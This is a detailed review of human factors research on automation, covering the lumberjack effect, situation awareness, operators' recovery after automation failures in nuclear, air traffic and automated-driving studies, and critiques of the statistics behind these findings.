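Onnasch and colleagues considered the lumberjack effect fairly conclusively confirmed, but they were more cautious about the role of situation awareness. They also rejected the advice that a medium degree of automation is best. They thought every increase in automation adds some risk to recovery, so designers can't expect to find a level that offers the benefits without the risk.

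### When errors stand in for awareness

Onnasch and colleagues accepted two kinds of evidence that people had lost situation awareness. One was a direct measure, such as SAGAT or a questionnaire, and the other was behaviour that suggested the loss, including omission and commission errors. They reasoned that people who made these errors had not realized that the automation was wrong.

This is often true, but the situation-awareness theory has to prove it. In the second life-support experiment, one participant knew every reading that contradicted the aid and followed its diagnosis anyway. This method would count his error as evidence of low awareness. If commission errors are the measure of low awareness, low awareness can't explain them. It can't explain a poor return to manual control either, because the data would show only that people who use more automation tend to have both problems.

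The value for awareness in the first life-support experiment illustrates this. It is −0.707, although Manzey and colleagues did not measure awareness. The number probably comes from the commission errors. With the manual group included, there are four groups and therefore six pairs. The manual group did better than each of the aided groups, which gives three scores of −1, and the aided groups tied with each other. So

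tau = −3 / √(6 × 3) = −0.707

If the number comes from this experiment, a second problem is that the whole correlation is due to the difference between having an aid and having none. Awareness did not differ among the three aids, so the experiment provided no evidence that a higher degree of automation lowered it.

Without this experiment, the other ten average −0.25 for awareness, with a one-tailed p of about .09. Some of those ten may also rely on errors, so an estimate from direct measures alone could be higher or lower.

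### The line between information and action

Onnasch and colleagues then looked for conditions that made the trade-off worse. They reported that the harm was greatest when automation selected actions as well as gathering and analysing information. Six experiments had compared systems that selected actions with systems that did not, and their average for the return to manual control was −0.90, far worse than the overall −0.34.

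They explained this by the generation effect, the finding that people remember information better when they produce it themselves. When the automation fails, an operator who has worked out what to do each time should understand the situation better than one who has been reading recommendations.

Only two of the six experiments, the first life-support experiment (−0.816) and the sleep-loss study (−1), have a value for the return to manual control. Their average is −0.91, and both came from the same laboratory and used the same simulator. The other four contributed to other columns. For example, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman's 2007 experiment on a simulated command-and-control task scores +0.84 for routine performance but has no value for the return to manual control, because Onnasch and colleagues counted only complete breakdowns for that measure, not bad advice from an aid.

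Neither experiment shows that the harm begins at the line between information and action. In the first, users of the diagnosis aid and the advice aid recovered equally well, even though the two aids fall on opposite sides of that line. Only users of the full aid, which also carried out the repair, did worse. The sleep-loss study compared the diagnosis aid with the full aid and tested nothing in between, so it can't show which additional function caused the harm.

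If anything, these two experiments suggest that the harm starts when automation carries out the actions. Missed practice at the controls therefore seems a more likely explanation than the generation effect, because users of the advice aid didn't have to choose the actions either and still recovered well.

The distinction between information and action may matter more when an aid gives wrong advice, as Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment suggested. But that experiment concerns commission errors, so designers can't use it to predict how people will cope without the aid.

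Without the two life-support studies, the average for the return to manual control shrinks from −0.34 to −0.17 across the remaining seven experiments, and the one-tailed p-value rises to about .14. The claim that more automation makes recovery harder therefore depends heavily on two experiments whose own reports present the evidence cautiously.

### Does recovery suffer where awareness does?

If automation harms recovery by lowering awareness, the experiments with the largest drops in awareness should have the worst recoveries. Six experiments appear to have values for both. Five were discussed earlier, and the sixth is a 2005 study of air traffic controllers by Metzger and Parasuraman.

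| Experiment | Awareness | Return to manual control |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing routes (Endsley and Kiris) | −0.84 | −0.84 |
| Telerobot (Kaber, Onal and Endsley) | −0.63 | −0.41 |
| Moving boxes (Endsley and Kaber) | +0.60 | +0.03 |
| Space capsule (Manzey and colleagues) | −0.71 | −0.82 |
| Space capsule after sleep loss (Reichenbach and colleagues) | 0 | −1 |
| Air traffic control (Metzger and Parasuraman) | 0 | 0 |

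The two columns are positively correlated (r is about 0.6), but with six experiments a correlation this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

Some of the awareness values are also doubtful. The value for the first space-capsule experiment seems to be a count of commission errors, and the sleep-loss study likewise recorded errors and checking. Endsley has said that Metzger and Parasuraman did not measure awareness. The three remaining experiments, all by Endsley and her collaborators, are in the order the theory predicts, but three unrelated pairs of numbers would be in that order by chance one time in six.

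More experiments of this kind would give a more precise estimate of the correlation but would not show what caused it. A task that makes it easy to stop paying attention might also give people little practice at the controls. Awareness and recovery would then decline together even if neither affected the other.

### Professional operators

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubted that the lumberjack effect applies to professionals. In their 2018 paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students. In one of those four, Calhoun, Draper and Ruff recruited military personnel who had no expertise in the task.

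Jamieson and Skraaning listed the results of these four experiments and found little sign of the lumberjack effect. They were right that there was little evidence for the effect, but there was also little against it. Only Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment had a value for the return to manual control, and that value was zero. Onnasch and colleagues had reported that expertise made no difference to the trade-off, but with only one such value they could hardly have detected a difference. Endsley later added that Calhoun's experiment had only six participants and that Cummings and Mitchell's, another of the four, had three per condition.

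Jamieson and Skraaning also questioned whether levels of automation help designers. Several airlines dropped policies that arranged cockpit automation in a simple hierarchy after finding that pilots switched the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off in combinations that did not fit a single order. Endsley took the opposing view in the same journal that year, in a paper that SA Technologies lists as *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design*.

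Their own evidence comes from full-scope simulators, which reproduce the systems of a whole nuclear power plant. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) analysed an experiment in which licensed crews followed realistic procedures to test the plant's pressure relief system, using a computerized procedure system. The crews worked without automation of the procedure and at three increasing degrees of automation. During the test, a valve failed to close and the crew had to deal with it.

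Eight crews each worked under all four conditions. To assess situation awareness, the experimenters asked the operators afterwards to judge how important various plant parameters had been. The operators' scores rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure.

The rise in awareness is weaker evidence than it first appears. Jamieson and Skraaning's (2018) slide presentation *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, which includes the same experiment, gives the overall test as F(3,63) = 2.68, p = .05, which corresponds to about 11 per cent of the relevant variation. They report 30 per cent, but according to their earlier critique that figure comes from a test for a straight-line trend.

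They also converted the result to a tau of +1 to compare it with the values from Onnasch and colleagues. Under the ranking rule, four conditions score +1 only if all six pairs differ significantly, which seems unlikely when the overall test is borderline. So converting results to ranks can exaggerate evidence against the lumberjack effect as easily as evidence for it.

As the degree of automation rose, the operators reported more difficulty staying in the loop (F(3,63) = 5.12) and poorer cooperation with the automation (F(3,63) = 14.69). Both effects were statistically stronger than the rise in awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these opinions little weight because performance had not changed.

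### Three other nuclear studies

The presentation covers three further studies. In a 2002 experiment at a simulator of the French electricity company EDF, participants worked more efficiently with automated procedures when nothing went wrong (F(2,10) = 6.80, p < .014). The degree of automation did not affect their awareness, workload or response to failures. If everyone used all three versions of the procedures, as these statistics suggest, there were only six participants. Jamieson and Skraaning describe them in one place as mostly engineers and in another as licensed operators, so it isn't clear how well the results apply to professional operators.

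In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when it ran into trouble. An expert pressed a button whenever the crew seemed to be out of the loop. The researchers used these judgements and other signs of trouble, such as poor task performance, to identify 17 probable out-of-the-loop episodes. After examining them with plant experts, they concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. The study had no comparison group with less automation, so it can suggest that severe problems were rare under high automation, but it can't show that the automation made no difference.

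The third study raises a more basic problem, which is the difficulty of measuring how automated a scenario is. In 1998, experts classified six realistic scenarios as involving high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later checked these classifications against records of what the plant's controllers, protection systems and automatic programs had done. They tried counting how often the devices acted, adding up how long they were active and subtracting the operators' manual work. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any classification.

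In all 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues pooled, one system clearly had more automation than another. Designs for a working plant are harder to rank because a plant has many automatic devices that start and stop independently. Even if the lumberjack effect is real, an engineer can't use it to compare two designs without some way to tell which is more automated.

Evidence from another realistic setting supports the favourable half of the lumberjack effect. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. studied a complex control environment and found that workload fell as automation increased, both in normal operation and during disruptions. Performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. But the automation could still help during these disruptions, so the results don't show how those people would have managed if it had failed.

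### Was it a fair test?

Wickens and colleagues agreed that the field needed more studies with professionals, but they argued that the 2020 study had not properly tested the lumberjack effect. Their main objection was that a valve had failed while the automation, a procedure system, kept working. A system that helps people manage faults might well help more when it is more automated. In a proper test, the procedure system itself would have shut down, recommended a wrong step or failed to report the state of the valve.

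Endsley also defended the lumberjack effect, but she disagreed with this objection and thought the valve failure was representative of many automation failures. Who is right depends on what an operator has handed over to the procedure system. If crews had relied on it to show whether the valve had closed, and it failed to do so, they were in much the same position as the plant operator whose diagnostic aid missed the worn pump. If it showed them the valve's true state and guided them through the repair, they never had to work without it.

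Wickens and colleagues also objected that the awareness measure relied on questions about importance, which partly test general knowledge of the plant, whereas SAGAT tests knowledge of current values. An operator can know that a valve's state is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley added that crews answered after the scenario, when they might already have worked out what had happened. Someone who was confused for five minutes and then understood could score as well as someone who understood immediately.

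This is a strong objection, but it also applies to the evidence for the lumberjack effect. Onnasch and colleagues had accepted commission errors as evidence of awareness, and these are less direct than the operators' importance ratings, which are at least answers to questions about the plant.

The experiment was also small. With eight crews, a comparison of two conditions has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it exceeds one standard deviation of the variation between crews, so a moderate loss of performance could easily have gone unnoticed. Endsley pointed out that every scenario involved a valve that stayed open, so crews probably expected trouble after the first one. She also noted that they had no competing task to distract them from the procedure.

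Wickens and colleagues also objected that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance after failures. This is correct, but it matters less than their other criticisms, because a clear loss of performance after failures would be important whether or not routine work had improved. Finally, they argued that the operators' own reports of out-of-the-loop problems supported the lumberjack effect, and that Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted them. Professionals' opinions deserve attention, especially when a small experiment finds no effect on performance, but operators may also dislike automation for reasons unrelated to how well they would handle a failure.

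Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), their response to this critique. They suspect that lumberjack effects outside the laboratory are trivially small. That may be true, but an experiment with eight crews is too imprecise to rule out larger effects.

Endsley argues more broadly that automation makes out-of-the-loop problems more likely without causing them every time, so a few studies that find no such effect do not refute the lumberjack effect. She cites a review of 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation and attributes 58 per cent of them to people being out of the loop or lacking awareness. These cases show that professionals have such problems in real cockpits. But a review of only accidents and incidents can't show how often the same automation prevented one, or whether crews with less automation would have coped better.

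She also argues that a rise in awareness would not be surprising in the nuclear experiment, because automation frees attention and the crews had nothing else to attend to. The same argument could explain her results with the moving boxes, but it is weak in both cases because the theory doesn't predict whether awareness will rise or fall.

### What counts as an automation failure

The argument about the valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to propose a taxonomy of automation failures. An "elementary failure" is a fault in the automation itself, such as a programming error or a loss of power. In a "systemic failure", the automation interacts badly with the systems around it. A broken sensor may give it false information, or it may hide a fault by compensating for it, as the autopilot did with the failing engine of the Boeing 747 over the Pacific. A "human-automation interaction breakdown" happens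 when the design doesn't suit the people using it, for example when the automation changes mode without making this clear. They list human and organizational mistakes separately, including poor training and switching the automation off by accident.

Skraaning and Jamieson complain that experimenters rely too much on sudden, unexplained losses of an automatic function. Driving studies are no less narrow, but they rely on a different kind of failure. Kanaan and Donmez classified the failures in 93 driving studies and found that 82 used interaction breakdowns, mostly the car entering an unexpected mode, and only two used systemic failures.

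The two errors and the return to manual control arise from different failures of the automation, which matters for the situation-awareness theory. Onnasch and colleagues measured the return to manual control only after complete breakdowns, so their average of −0.34 is little evidence of what happens when an aid keeps running on false information.

Awareness could also matter more in some of these cases than in others. When an aid crashes and its screen goes dark, the operator knows at once that she has to take over. If a sensor sticks and the aid keeps displaying normal values, she has to notice that something is wrong before she can recover. In the simulated air traffic task used in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, nothing on the display showed that the automation had failed, and people with less automation resolved the missed conflicts faster.

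Endsley objects that the taxonomy mixes causes with effects. For example, an operator may switch automation off by accident because a control is badly designed, so the same event could belong in two categories. She also sees no evidence so far that people respond differently to the different kinds of failure. Researchers could test whether they do by giving crews the same automation and the same plant fault, and having the automation either shut down visibly or continue with a false sensor reading. They would need to time noticing the problem separately from fixing it. If more automation delayed only the noticing, better alarms might remove most of the harm. If it also slowed the repair after crews had understood the fault, crews would need more practice at the controls.

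## Air traffic control: stepping in when the automation misses a conflict

Air traffic controllers have to foresee which aircraft will come too close to each other and move one of them in time. Natalie Griffiths, Vanessa Bowden, Serena Wee and Shayne Loft simulated this job in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. Two aircraft were in conflict if they were going to break the minimum separation of 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. The 204 student participants had automation to help with conflicts, but it missed six of the 30. When it missed one, no alarm sounded until the aircraft were already too close.

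Half the students had a version of the automation that coloured every pair of aircraft flying at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs were real conflicts and others would narrowly miss each other. The student had to identify the real conflicts and resolve each one by clicking on both aircraft, which sent one of them 1,000 feet higher. The other half had a version that resolved conflicts by itself as soon as the student accepted the second aircraft into the sector. Both versions missed the same six conflicts. Over three half-hour scenarios, with about eight aircraft on the screen at a time, all the students also had to accept arriving aircraft and hand over departing ones.

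Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed (d = 0.46). If the times were roughly normally distributed, a random student with the less automated colouring version would be faster than a random student with the other about 63 per cent of the time. The share of missed conflicts that students caught did not differ reliably between the versions (p = .14). The times cover only the conflicts that students caught. There was no manual group, so the 12.1-second difference is only between two kinds of automation.

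The colouring version gave its users much more practice at judging pairs of aircraft. They had up to 42 coloured pairs to judge (24 conflicts and 18 near-misses), while the other group rarely had to judge a pair unless they suspected a miss. Judging those pairs would also have kept them looking at altitudes and courses, so better awareness could explain their speed equally well. They also made more false alarms (d = 0.63), so a third possibility is that they acted on weaker evidence. But colouring a near-miss makes a false alarm more likely, so this doesn't show that they were hasty about the uncoloured pairs. The researchers did not measure awareness because they wanted to avoid further interrupting an already long session.

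### One missed conflict or the whole job

When the automation and the controller both miss a conflict, Skitka would count the controller's miss as an omission error, while Griffiths, Bowden, Wee and Loft count it as a failure to return to manual control.

Their label is defensible, because the automation was supposed to deal with that pair and the student had to do it instead. But very little returns to manual control. The automation keeps working on the other aircraft, and after two clicks the student goes back to supervising it. The researchers acknowledge that their transition is simpler than those in real work. A controller whose tools all stop working is in a different position:

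| | Catching one missed conflict | Taking over after a breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| How the controller finds out | By examining the pair herself | Often from the display, because the tools disappear |
| What she has to know | Where two aircraft are heading, and that the automation has not dealt with them | Where every aircraft is heading, and which changes are already under way |
| What she has to do | One short action | The whole task, until the automation returns |

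To catch a conflict that the automation has missed, a controller needs only a little knowledge, but it has to be current. She could have an excellent picture of the sector and still miss the conflict because she last looked at that corner before the second aircraft arrived, while a controller with a patchy picture might happen to be looking there. A SAGAT score averaged over random freezes would therefore be a poor guide to who catches a particular conflict, but it should be a better guide to who copes with a breakdown, because coping requires knowledge of the whole sector. After a visible breakdown, though, a controller with an outdated picture knows that she has to rebuild it, and may have time to do so.

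The overlap in labels can make the situation-awareness explanation look better than it is. Under that explanation, omission errors and poor recoveries have the same cause, but a researcher who counts the same missed conflict as both would probably find that they go together anyway. The overlap also affects how studies can be combined. For instance, the 12.1 seconds does not belong in the pooled average for the return to manual control, which covers only complete breakdowns.

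### Workload, fatigue and trust

Every three minutes, the simulation paused and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. For each missed conflict, the researchers averaged the two preceding ratings and compared the result with the student's average over the session. This shows whether people do worse when they are, for example, more tired than usual for them.

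The odds of a student catching a conflict the automation had missed fell by a factor of 1.75 for each point that workload rose above the student's own average, and by a factor of 1.40 for each such point of fatigue. Each point of trust above the student's average raised the odds by a factor of 1.36. For a student who normally catches 80 per cent of missed conflicts (an invented figure), one extra point of workload would lower that to about 70 per cent and one extra point of fatigue to 74, while one extra point of trust would raise it to 84. Students who were generally more tired than others also caught fewer. Engagement made no difference, and across the two versions none of the four ratings predicted how fast people responded.

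These ratings therefore don't explain the extra 12.1 seconds well. Students with the more automated version were about as tired as the others and, if anything, reported slightly less workload (p = .08). They trusted their automation much more (d = 0.95), but higher trust was associated with catching more conflicts. The group with more automation should therefore have done at least as well if differences between the groups worked like changes within one person, though they may not.

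Even with the more automated version, students missed more when their workload was higher than usual. This also counts against the idea that automation harms people by leaving them too little to do. It fits the earlier experiments on complacency, in which people overlooked faults when other tasks competed for their attention.

The evidence does not yet show that reducing workload would prevent misses. The researchers' models do not account for which conflict a student faced or how late in the session it came. A crowded screen might make a conflict harder to spot and also raise the workload rating, so misses and high ratings could occur together even if feeling busy did not cause the misses.

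The team's earlier experiment is another reason for caution, because its results were quite different. *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022) tested the more automated version on 102 students. A rise in trust slowed people whose trust was average or high, by 9.79 seconds per point among the most trusting. People who were generally less tired got faster when their fatigue rose, by 5.24 seconds per point. Workload had no effect. The 2025 study did find an effect of workload, but it did not reproduce the trust or fatigue effect.

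The 2025 students were more tired and busier than the 2022 group, and the researchers suggest that this may have changed the effects of fatigue and workload. The 2025 students had also spent an hour judging aircraft pairs beforehand, but they were as fast and accurate after a miss as the 2022 group. Another likely reason the two findings disappeared is that both were interactions, meaning that the effect of a change in someone's trust or fatigue depended on how that person compared with everyone else. Interactions are hard to estimate precisely when each person gives only six responses.

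The researchers hope that such ratings could eventually control adaptive automation, which would adjust how much help people get to how they are doing. But rising trust would be a warning sign according to the 2022 results and reassuring according to the 2025 results. The researchers suggest that the 2025 result may arise because people trust an aid more once they have learned when it goes wrong. Fatigue and workload look more promising, since higher levels of either were associated with more misses in 2025, but those results also need replication.

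### Adding a second aid

A controller could have automation that both colours pairs of aircraft and resolves conflicts. If the automation missed a conflict when resolving them, the colouring would usually still show it. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 participants and a single failure.

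| Automation | What failed | Participants who missed the failure, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | |
| Both | Resolving | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Both | Both | 15 points more |
| Colouring only | Colouring | 42 points more |

When the colouring kept working, participants with both aids also detected the failure 23.6 seconds faster than those with only the resolving aid. When the colouring failed too, they did worse than if they had never had it. Bowden and colleagues think participants relied too much on the colours to decide where to look.

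Whether the second aid is worth adding depends on how often the two fail together. Let q be the share of the resolving aid's failures in which the colouring fails too. The second aid reduces misses on average if

0.15 × q < 0.08 × (1 − q)

which gives q < 0.35. So it helps if the colouring still works in at least about two thirds of the cases where the resolving aid fails. This is a rough figure from small groups, and it leaves out the gain in speed. Two aids that depend on the same radar data or the same flight plans might easily fail together more often than that. An engineer would do better to give the second aid a separate source of information than to make it slightly more accurate.

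The bottom row of the table seems to contradict the experiment with six failures. In that experiment, students with only the colouring version caught the conflicts the aid missed about as often as the other students, and faster. In the bottom row, people with only the colouring missed the failure far more often than people with only the resolving aid, the reverse of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The number of failures may explain the difference. Students whose aid missed one conflict in five had reason to check uncoloured pairs, while people whose aid failed only once had no such reason before the failure. On this reading, people who do more of the work by hand can still be fully occupied with the pairs the aid has picked out and know almost nothing about the rest.

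Bowden, Long and Loft examined a different remedy in *Reducing the costs of automation failure by providing voluntary automation checking tools* (2024). A controller can use such a tool to check the automation at any time, but if she suspects nothing, she has no reason to open it. The tool could still help to separate two explanations for a late intervention: poor awareness of the traffic and reluctance to overrule the automation. The moment she opens it roughly indicates when she became suspicious, and any further delay before she acts is time spent deciding what to believe. If automation lengthened only that further delay, the controller had noticed the problem in time but hesitated to act, which would be hard to attribute to poor awareness.

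### Skill and awareness as predictors

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, tested how well people could judge by themselves whether two aircraft would conflict, and then had them supervise automation that sometimes failed. Those with better manual skill intervened faster and more accurately. This confirms one part of the lost-skill explanation, that skill matters after a failure. But the skill differences existed before anyone used the automation, so they don't show that automation wears skill away. Skill also left much of the variation unexplained.

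In her Texas Tech University thesis, *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, Sethumadhavan measured awareness and recovery in the same experiment. Seventy-two participants controlled simulated traffic with a collision-detection system that automated one of the four stages. When the system was unreliable, participants took longer to detect an upcoming collision if their system automated any of the later stages than if it only acquired information.

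She then tested whether awareness accounted for the delay, and found that knowledge of the aircraft's altitudes and destinations did. Participants who knew less about these were slower. Her mediation analysis estimates how much response time changes with awareness among people who have the same automation, which is missing from Endsley and Kiris's report. It is some of the most direct support for the situation-awareness explanation in this field. The result is also plausible, since a controller needs to know the altitudes and destinations of two aircraft to foresee that they will meet.

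The study has two weaknesses, however. Sethumadhavan measured awareness by how closely participants monitored the aircraft's attributes, which makes awareness hard to distinguish from attention. Someone who knows an aircraft's altitude has probably looked at it recently, so if misdirected attention were the cause, we would expect the same result. She also did not change awareness directly, and people who keep track of altitudes may also be better at judging collisions, as we would expect from the 2024 study of manual skill.

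In air traffic control, automating the analysis was enough to slow people down. In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, where an alarm announced every fault, people recovered well unless the aid had also carried out the repairs. In air traffic control, a person has to find the missed conflict first, and any aid that does the analysis removes a reason to keep looking.

Sethumadhavan had expected one failure to make people more cautious. But she told General Aviation News (2009) that when the automation failed again in another scenario, the groups with more automation were still less aware and slower. This seems to conflict with the finding by Bahner and colleagues that people who had experienced missed alarms in training made fewer omission errors. However, Sethumadhavan was comparing groups with each other, so everyone may have improved after the first failure while the gap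 between the groups remained.

### Professional controllers

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced, fully qualified controllers rather than students new to the task, who might be unusually easy to mislead. The controllers worked under Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots would choose their own course, altitude and speed and take the main responsibility for keeping their aircraft apart. Controllers would step in only if the distance between aircraft fell below a set value.

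A conflict-detection aid improved the controllers' performance and lowered their workload while it was reliable. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one conflict better when they worked by hand than when they had the aid. This experiment, unlike the 2025 one by Griffiths and her colleagues, included a comparison with manual work. Its result suggests that professional experience does not protect people from this kind of error, but it rests on a single conflict, which may have been unusual.

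Metzger and Parasuraman found that controllers were worse at detecting a conflict while a faulty aid was running than when they had no aid. The pooled analysis leaves this effect out, so its value of zero for the return to manual control in this study, whatever comparison lies behind it, does not mean that the controllers did as well with a faulty aid as with none.

Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, tested professional controllers both without automated tools and with faulty ones in a single session. Twenty controllers took part, and the researchers analysed data from 17. The controllers worked for eight minutes with a full set of tools, including one that adjusted the speeds of conflicting aircraft, and then for eight minutes without them. The tools returned for the last eight minutes with faults.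 The conflict solver marked some aircraft as taken care of when it had not resolved the conflict. This is worse than giving no alert, as in the student experiments, because a controller who believed the mark would make a commission error by following false information. Traffic was heavy throughout, with more than 15 aircraft on average and up to three conflicts at once.

Borghini and colleagues studied how mental states interact. They estimated controllers' workload, attention, stress, vigilance and effort from recordings of brain activity, but none of these measures shows whether a controller knew that two aircraft were converging. The three phases also came in a fixed order, so practice and tiredness changed along with the automation. A similar experiment that measured what controllers knew about the traffic could show whether that knowledge helps them when the tools are unavailable, and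 whether it also helps when the tools mislead them.

The researchers' measure of performance is an awkward substitute for recovery time. Once a minute, a window popped up and the controllers rated how well they were managing. The researchers divided an expert's rating by the controller's own and then by the time the controller took to respond to the window. They did this to correct for people who over- or underrate themselves, but it greatly raises the scores of controllers who rate themselves low. A controller who gets a 3 out of 5 from the expert and a 1 from herself scores three times as high as an equally quick controller who gets a 5 from both the expert and herself.

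## Automated driving: how long drivers need to regain awareness of the traffic

When a car stops driving itself, the driver must take over the whole task at once, often at motorway speed. How ready she is depends partly on what she was allowed to do beforehand. Most researchers use the levels of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering body. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road. At Level 3, she may read or watch a film, but she must take back control when the car issues a takeover request, which may be a sound, a symbol on a display or a vibration in the seat.

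### The phases of a takeover

The driver has to notice the takeover request or the failure, look at the road, put her hands and feet on the controls, work out what the traffic is doing, brake or steer, and then settle into steady driving. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) collects timings from earlier simulator experiments. In one experiment, drivers looked up from their other task after half a second on average, touched the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked a mirror after about three. Other experiments suggest that drivers may need 20 or even 40 seconds to regain fully stable control.

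The physical phases are quick because they need little thought. A typical request signals that the driver must act but not why, so she can have her hands on the wheel before she has looked in a mirror. The usual way of timing takeovers doesn't show whether the driver has looked. In *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues counted an intervention as soon as a driver turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by more than a tenth of its travel, and she could do either without knowing whether there was a car beside her.

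Driving researchers have used "out of the loop" both for drivers who are not operating the controls and for drivers who are not paying attention. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2019) separates physical control from monitoring. A driver is in the loop if she controls the car and monitors the situation, on the loop if she monitors while the car drives, and out of the loop if she does neither. A driver who takes the wheel is therefore not back in the loop until she is also monitoring the situation.

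This definition describes the driver's state without assuming that it makes her perform worse, so researchers can test whether it does. Merat and colleagues write that this link is often suggested but still lacks concrete evidence. They also divide driving into nested tasks: moment-to-moment steering and braking, manoeuvres such as changing lanes, and finding the way. A driver may be able to keep the car in its lane within two seconds of a request to take over but still know too little about the traffic to change lanes.

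### What drivers learn in twenty seconds

Lu and colleagues measured how fast people build a picture of the traffic. They showed 34 participants 24 animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from a car in the middle lane travelling at 28 metres per second (about 63 miles per hour). Each clip lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and included four or six other cars. Afterwards the participants placed cars on a top-down view of the road and marked each as slower than, faster than or as fast as their own car.

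The experimenters divided the participants into two groups, which watched each scene for different lengths of time but saw the same final moment. This separates the effect of viewing time from the difficulty of the scene.

Participants needed longer to judge the cars' relative speeds than to count or locate the cars. Their errors no longer fell significantly after about seven seconds for the number of cars and about 12 seconds for position. Their judgments of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds, and the group with the longer clip judged speeds more accurately in 23 of the 24 scenes. This order makes sense, because a driver has to find a car before she can watch how its position changes. Participants also glanced at the mirrors less often as a clip went on, which fits the same order.

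Lu and colleagues think they may have underestimated the time that real drivers need. Their participants were mostly young people from an engineering university who knew what they would have to reproduce and had not been looking at a phone beforehand.

But the test was also stricter than driving in some ways. It counted every car equally, including cars far behind that a driver could safely ignore. The other cars' speeds stayed within 2.5 metres per second of the participant's. At that difference, a car 50 metres behind takes 20 seconds to catch up, so a driver who misjudges its speed has time to correct her mistake. A car gaining 11 metres per second would catch up in 4.5 seconds, but it would grow much faster in the mirror, so she would probably recognize the danger sooner. The test's result of 20 seconds is therefore a poor estimate of how long a driver needs before she can drive safely.

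In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016), Samuel and colleagues tested a skill closer to safe driving, the detection of hidden hazards. They returned control to drivers 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard might appear, and compared them with drivers who had driven manually throughout. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as the manual drivers.

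Drivers may misjudge when they are ready to take over, and an instruction to do so "when you feel ready" relies on that judgement. In the main experiment by Lu and colleagues, participants who said that a clip was too short or the task too difficult were not reliably less accurate than the others.

### How soon drivers take over

Drivers usually act long before they could have such a complete picture of the traffic. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table gives the main differences they found between conditions within the same study.

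| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time before the car reaches its limit | 1.35 s slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 s faster |
| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| A visual task without a handheld device, instead of no task | 0.29 s slower |

A request with sound or vibration also produced responses about 1.4 seconds faster than a purely visual one, though few studies compared them.

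Zhang and colleagues explain the first row by motivation. A driver who has time uses it to check her mirrors or adjust her seat, so a longer takeover time does not necessarily mean that she is less able. A driver who takes over after five seconds might be confused or careful, and a very fast response may be a panicked swerve. The pooled times do not measure how well people drove afterwards.

The improvement from a first takeover to a second resembles the first-failure effect, in which people respond especially poorly to the first failure after a period of reliable automation. It can also make drivers look better prepared in experiments than they are. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same participants went through several conditions, so many of them had practice that a driver whose car requests a takeover once a year would lack. The average takeover times are also too low because they leave out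 people who never responded.

### A warning of ten seconds

Multiplying each average time by a speed of 28 metres per second gives the distance the car travels in that time. In the last three rows, the time is the viewing time that Lu and colleagues found plus half a second for looking up.

| What the driver has done or learned | Time after the request | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 0.5 s | 14 m |
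| Touched the wheel | 1.5 s | 42 m |
| Begun to steer or brake | 2.7 s | 76 m |
| Checked a mirror | 3 s | 84 m |
| Learned how many cars there are | 7.5 s | 210 m |
| Learned where they are | 12.5 s | 350 m |
| Learned their relative speeds | over 20.5 s | over 574 m |

Suppose the car warns its driver ten seconds before it would reach an obstacle in its lane. If nobody brakes, it covers 280 metres in that time. The average driver begins to act with about 200 metres left, but she would need 70 metres more than the available 280 to form a settled picture of where the other cars are.

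If she only has to stop, she has plenty of time. Braking at 6 metres per second squared (an invented but realistic figure), she needs

28² / (2 × 6) ≈ 65 metres

A driver who covers 76 metres before acting needs 141 metres in total, or about five seconds of warning. A driver who takes six seconds to respond needs 233 metres, or just over eight seconds.

A driver needs to know what is beside and behind her to change lanes safely, and whether a lorry is close behind before she brakes hard. A warning can therefore give her enough time to stop but too little to choose well between stopping and steering round. However, the rows come from different experiments, and she keeps learning about the traffic after she takes the wheel. She may also need to know about only one or two of the other cars.

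### Drivers who looked and did nothing

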